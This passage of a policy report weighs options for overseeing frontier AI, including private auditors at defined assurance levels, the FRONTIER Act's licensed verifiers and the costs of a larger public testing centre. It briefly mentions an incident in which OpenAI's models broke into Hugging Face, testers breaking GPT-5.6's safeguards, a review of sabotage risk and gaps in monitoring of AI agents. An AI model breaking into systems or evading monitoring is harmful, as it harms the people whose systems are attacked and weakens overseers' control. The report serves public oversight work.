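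| Changes to the EU code of practice | Partly; some duties became weaker and others survived | Developers had an interest and special access; the drafts do not show whose arguments prevailed | Lacks data |
| California's SB 1047 | Disputed, since people disagreed about whether the bill was good | Companies fought it, but the governor may have had other reasons | Lacks data |
| Companies' comments to US agencies | Not measured | Not measured | Lacks data |
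| International standard on managing AI, proposed for Europe | No; the Commission rejected its definition of risk | Companies tried | Fails |
| American centre told to stop publishing assessments | Yes, the public learns less | No sign that companies asked for it | Fails |
| Clifford at ARIA | No affected decision is known | No evidence | Fails |

No case fully meets the definition, which requires a repeated pattern. Even the executive order is a single decision. If later records showed that officials had wanted 90 days and gave way only because of the companies, the order would be strong evidence of influence and would count as one instance towards such a pattern.

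Clifford's case fails as an example of capture, but the government was still right to want safeguards. Carpenter and Moss's standard is meant for judging what has already happened, whereas conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent harm, so they have to apply before anyone can prove that a decision has gone wrong.

The table omits joint testing because outsiders have so few early drafts to compare with the published findings. They can compare an executive order with its leaked draft, but if a tester softens a finding after a call from a developer, they see only the final version. Testing bodies could keep the testers' original findings and the developer's objections, and publish both once the model is on sale and the flaw is fixed.

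## Whether governments can borrow the capacity they lack

Governments already borrow some of the skill they need. NASA's engineers examined Toyota's software for a road-safety agency that had no software engineers, and Scale writes test questions for the American centre. Several American proposals go much further and would have outside organisations, licensed or supervised by the government, do most of the testing of frontier models.

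### The argument for private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for using private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, to check developers' safety and security claims. These auditors would have deep access to confidential information and would examine the whole company, because an audit limited to public models could miss a riskier one that the company uses only internally.

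Some supporters of private auditing accept that AISI and the American centre do valuable work, but doubt that governments can do enough of it. Frontier models change quickly, testing them takes specialised skill, and most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. They also argue that private auditing would stop any single institution from gaining too much control over the oversight of AI.

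In 2026, White House officials stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments, which supports the point about control. The point about skill is weaker, because AISI recruited testers who broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, though AISI is only one case and had unusually good access. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

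An audit could mean anything from a few weeks of tests to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditors use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
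| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access, staff interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

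The costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible. AAL-1 would do little about a company that deliberately hid a problem, as Volkswagen did.

The scheme still needs a capable state. The government would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need the government's final approval. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit public companies' accounts. Such a body could pay more than the civil service does. They expect that at AAL-4 the government would probably have to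 take part directly, to supply national security information and enforce the results.

### Who would choose, pay, see and act

Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private oversight bodies, and a developer could volunteer for oversight by one of them. A developer that met the body's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards.

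The legal protection gives developers a reason to join, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against developers choosing the least demanding body. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, warn that broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

The draft Great American AI Act would make outside verification compulsory. The American centre's director would license "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Each large developer would have to retain one within a year of the law's enactment, and again every six months, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. But developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, as Transformer points out.

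The same idea reappeared in July in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors. Its verification rules would apply only to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to get a finding softened before the government saw it. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

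The Federation of American Scientists would instead use federally funded research and development centres, which work for government agencies under long-term agreements. In its criticism of Executive Order 14409, it proposed that the Defense Department designate some of these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Because their agreements restrict outside work, the centres do not rely on money from developers. They also have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity.

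| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer for now, under standard terms | The developer at lower levels, someone else from AAL-3 | The company's board, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary | The company, its customers and insurers, and regulators where the law allows |
| Ball | The developer, from authorised bodies | Presumably the developer | The private body; others presumably see the certificate | The body, by refusing to certify |
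| Great American AI Act | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | The developer, with some sharing with enforcement authorities | The developer; the centre's director can order more audits |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | The Commerce Department and the developer; the public gets a redacted version | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
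| Federal research centres | The Defense Department | The federal government | Presumably the agencies involved | Federal agencies with security clearance |

In most of these schemes, the developer would choose its evaluator and probably pay it. The same arrangement produced unreliable audits in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the government to withdraw a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

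The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because auditors are much smaller than the developers they check and might refuse to examine the riskiest models if one lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection only for auditors who follow good practice, and they want to avoid leaving nobody liable.

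Independence is harder to arrange when there are so few frontier developers. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six AI developers would get about 17% from each. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more thorough remedy, an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

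Federal research centres avoid the financial conflict of interest but offer less protection from political control. A centre that depends on Defense Department contracts has far more reason to please the department than to please OpenAI. Testing under the executive order would also remain voluntary.

California has already passed a law of this kind, SB 813, which the governor signed in September, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verification organisations, CalMatters reports. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

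Some of these proposals are connected through Fathom, a policy organisation. Fathom developed the verification model behind the Great American AI Act, according to a staff member's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, and another member of its staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The agreement between these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently.

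### What outside evaluators have done so far

Private evaluators have mostly had far less access than these schemes assume. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, while a few received early or privileged access. Developers sometimes let government institutes see a model's reasoning or internal documents, but access to the model's inner workings remained rare. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what they examined, when they examined it, and what they published. Some system cards did not name the evaluators.

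METR has had some of the deepest access. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI had outsiders review its safety work for the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, somewhat like the nuclear companies in INPO.

METR also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models for the investigation. The credits alone were worth about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost. METR may have been frank about what it found, but an evaluator that needs a developer's help to afford an investigation would struggle to carry out one that the developer opposed.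 METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, and related models could have similar blind spots.

The best evidence that outside testing changes developers' practice comes from government testers. AISI and the American centre found problems before developers released their models, and the developers fixed them. Private evaluators may have had as much effect, but developers publish too little about the evaluators' work to show it. One likely exception is from October 2026, when METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents and OpenAI said it had extended the monitoring.

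A law like the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a right to the records, staff and systems they needed, so their past work, which depended on goodwill, is a poor guide to what they could do under such a law. Legal access would not solve the technical problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. Private testers face this difficulty as much as public ones do.

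### What a larger public body would cost

Governments can instead pay for the skill directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded American centre called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. The table compares it with the Institute for Progress's larger estimate and with two cheaper options.

| Option | Set-up | Each year |
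|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | $155–275 million | $67–155 million |
| Institute for Progress's fully equipped centre | No separate figure | $84 million |
| Small federal research centre for AI | No separate figure | A few tens of millions |
| Ten private audits at AAL-2 | None for the government | $10 million or more |

Over five years, CAISI+ would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for the Institute for Progress's version. Much of the difference comes from security. Some tests require the government to hold a copy of the model, which a hostile state might try to steal, so CAISI+ would have its own computing centre, built to resist such attacks. The centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Under the plan, the White House would also study whether CAISI+ needs legal power to demand models or issue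 subpoenas.

The institute would spend most of its budget on staff. Its formula implies about $7 million a year for contractors and grants and about $6 million for computing. The institute would rely on other agencies to help build tests for chemical and biological dangers, and would leave most tests of general ability to industry. Even its larger budget is modest beside the $850 million a year the United States would spend if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

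Money will not help the centre if hiring rules stop it from recruiting the right people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the government's usual pay cap, and they pay senior researchers at least five times the cap. The paper proposes a laboratory that would be a new federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department and could pay closer to market rates.

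A full-sized laboratory would probably cost more than the proposal implies. The proposal compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million, or about $186,000 per person with all costs included. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, allows $350,000 for each government employee. A laboratory that competed with AI companies for researchers would have to be smaller or more expensive. Recent research centres have also taken 12 to 18 months to set up, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

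The ten private audits in the table would cover five developers twice a year. They look cheap compared with a public centre, and the developers would probably pay for them. But the estimate leaves out the cost of supervising the auditors and may not cover new tests on the scale of AISI's Zero Energy.

The Institute for Progress also supports a charitable foundation that could raise money for NIST from industry and philanthropists. If developers contributed, NIST would have some of the same conflict of interest as private auditors.

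### What a government would have to keep

The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers decide, in part, which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable. They would propose their own tests and judge whether a developer had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. That judgement is partly technical and partly political, and voters cannot remove a verifier that makes it badly. A verifier might also leave out of its tests a danger it does not know how to measure.

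People who think governments can share even this task can point to the federal research centres. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. A government might need only a few good people to set objectives, far fewer than it would need to run the tests.

Judging the contractor takes more technical skill. An agency that wants to sponsor a new federal research centre must show that it has enough expertise to evaluate it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would have to find that "every element" of a verifier's plan was adequate before licensing the verifier, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. An official with no technical help could not honestly make either finding.

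This help could also come from outside. The bill provides for panels of experts to advise on licences, and the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to Stan. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body supervising auditors could have a second auditor repeat some of the work. But there would be few audits to sample. Suppose auditors produce ten reports a year and two are unsound. A second team that repeated two audits at random, the same 20% share as in Gujarat, would have only a 38% chance of picking at least one unsound report. Repeating five would raise the chance to 78%. Someone would still have to work out which team was right when the two disagreed.

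Sharing classified knowledge with outside organisations is easier than it may seem. The existing research centres do classified work for the Defense Department, and the proposed AI laboratory could do much of its security testing without classified information. A private auditor would find it harder to learn what intelligence agencies know about hostile groups, unless its staff obtained security clearances. The government could also run the classified part of a test itself and pay an outside organisation to do the rest.

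The decision itself is the hardest task for a government to hand to outsiders. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model, and would have to give the factual basis in writing. A secretary without in-house experts would have to trust either the verifier's warning or the developer's denial. Having experts does not guarantee a well-informed decision, however, since the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the export restrictions on Anthropic's models.

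The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which agencies make the final decision after an outside assessment. FedRAMP's assessors check a service against published security requirements, so an official with modest skill can follow their reports. Frontier AI has no comparable set of agreed tests, so the official has much more to judge.
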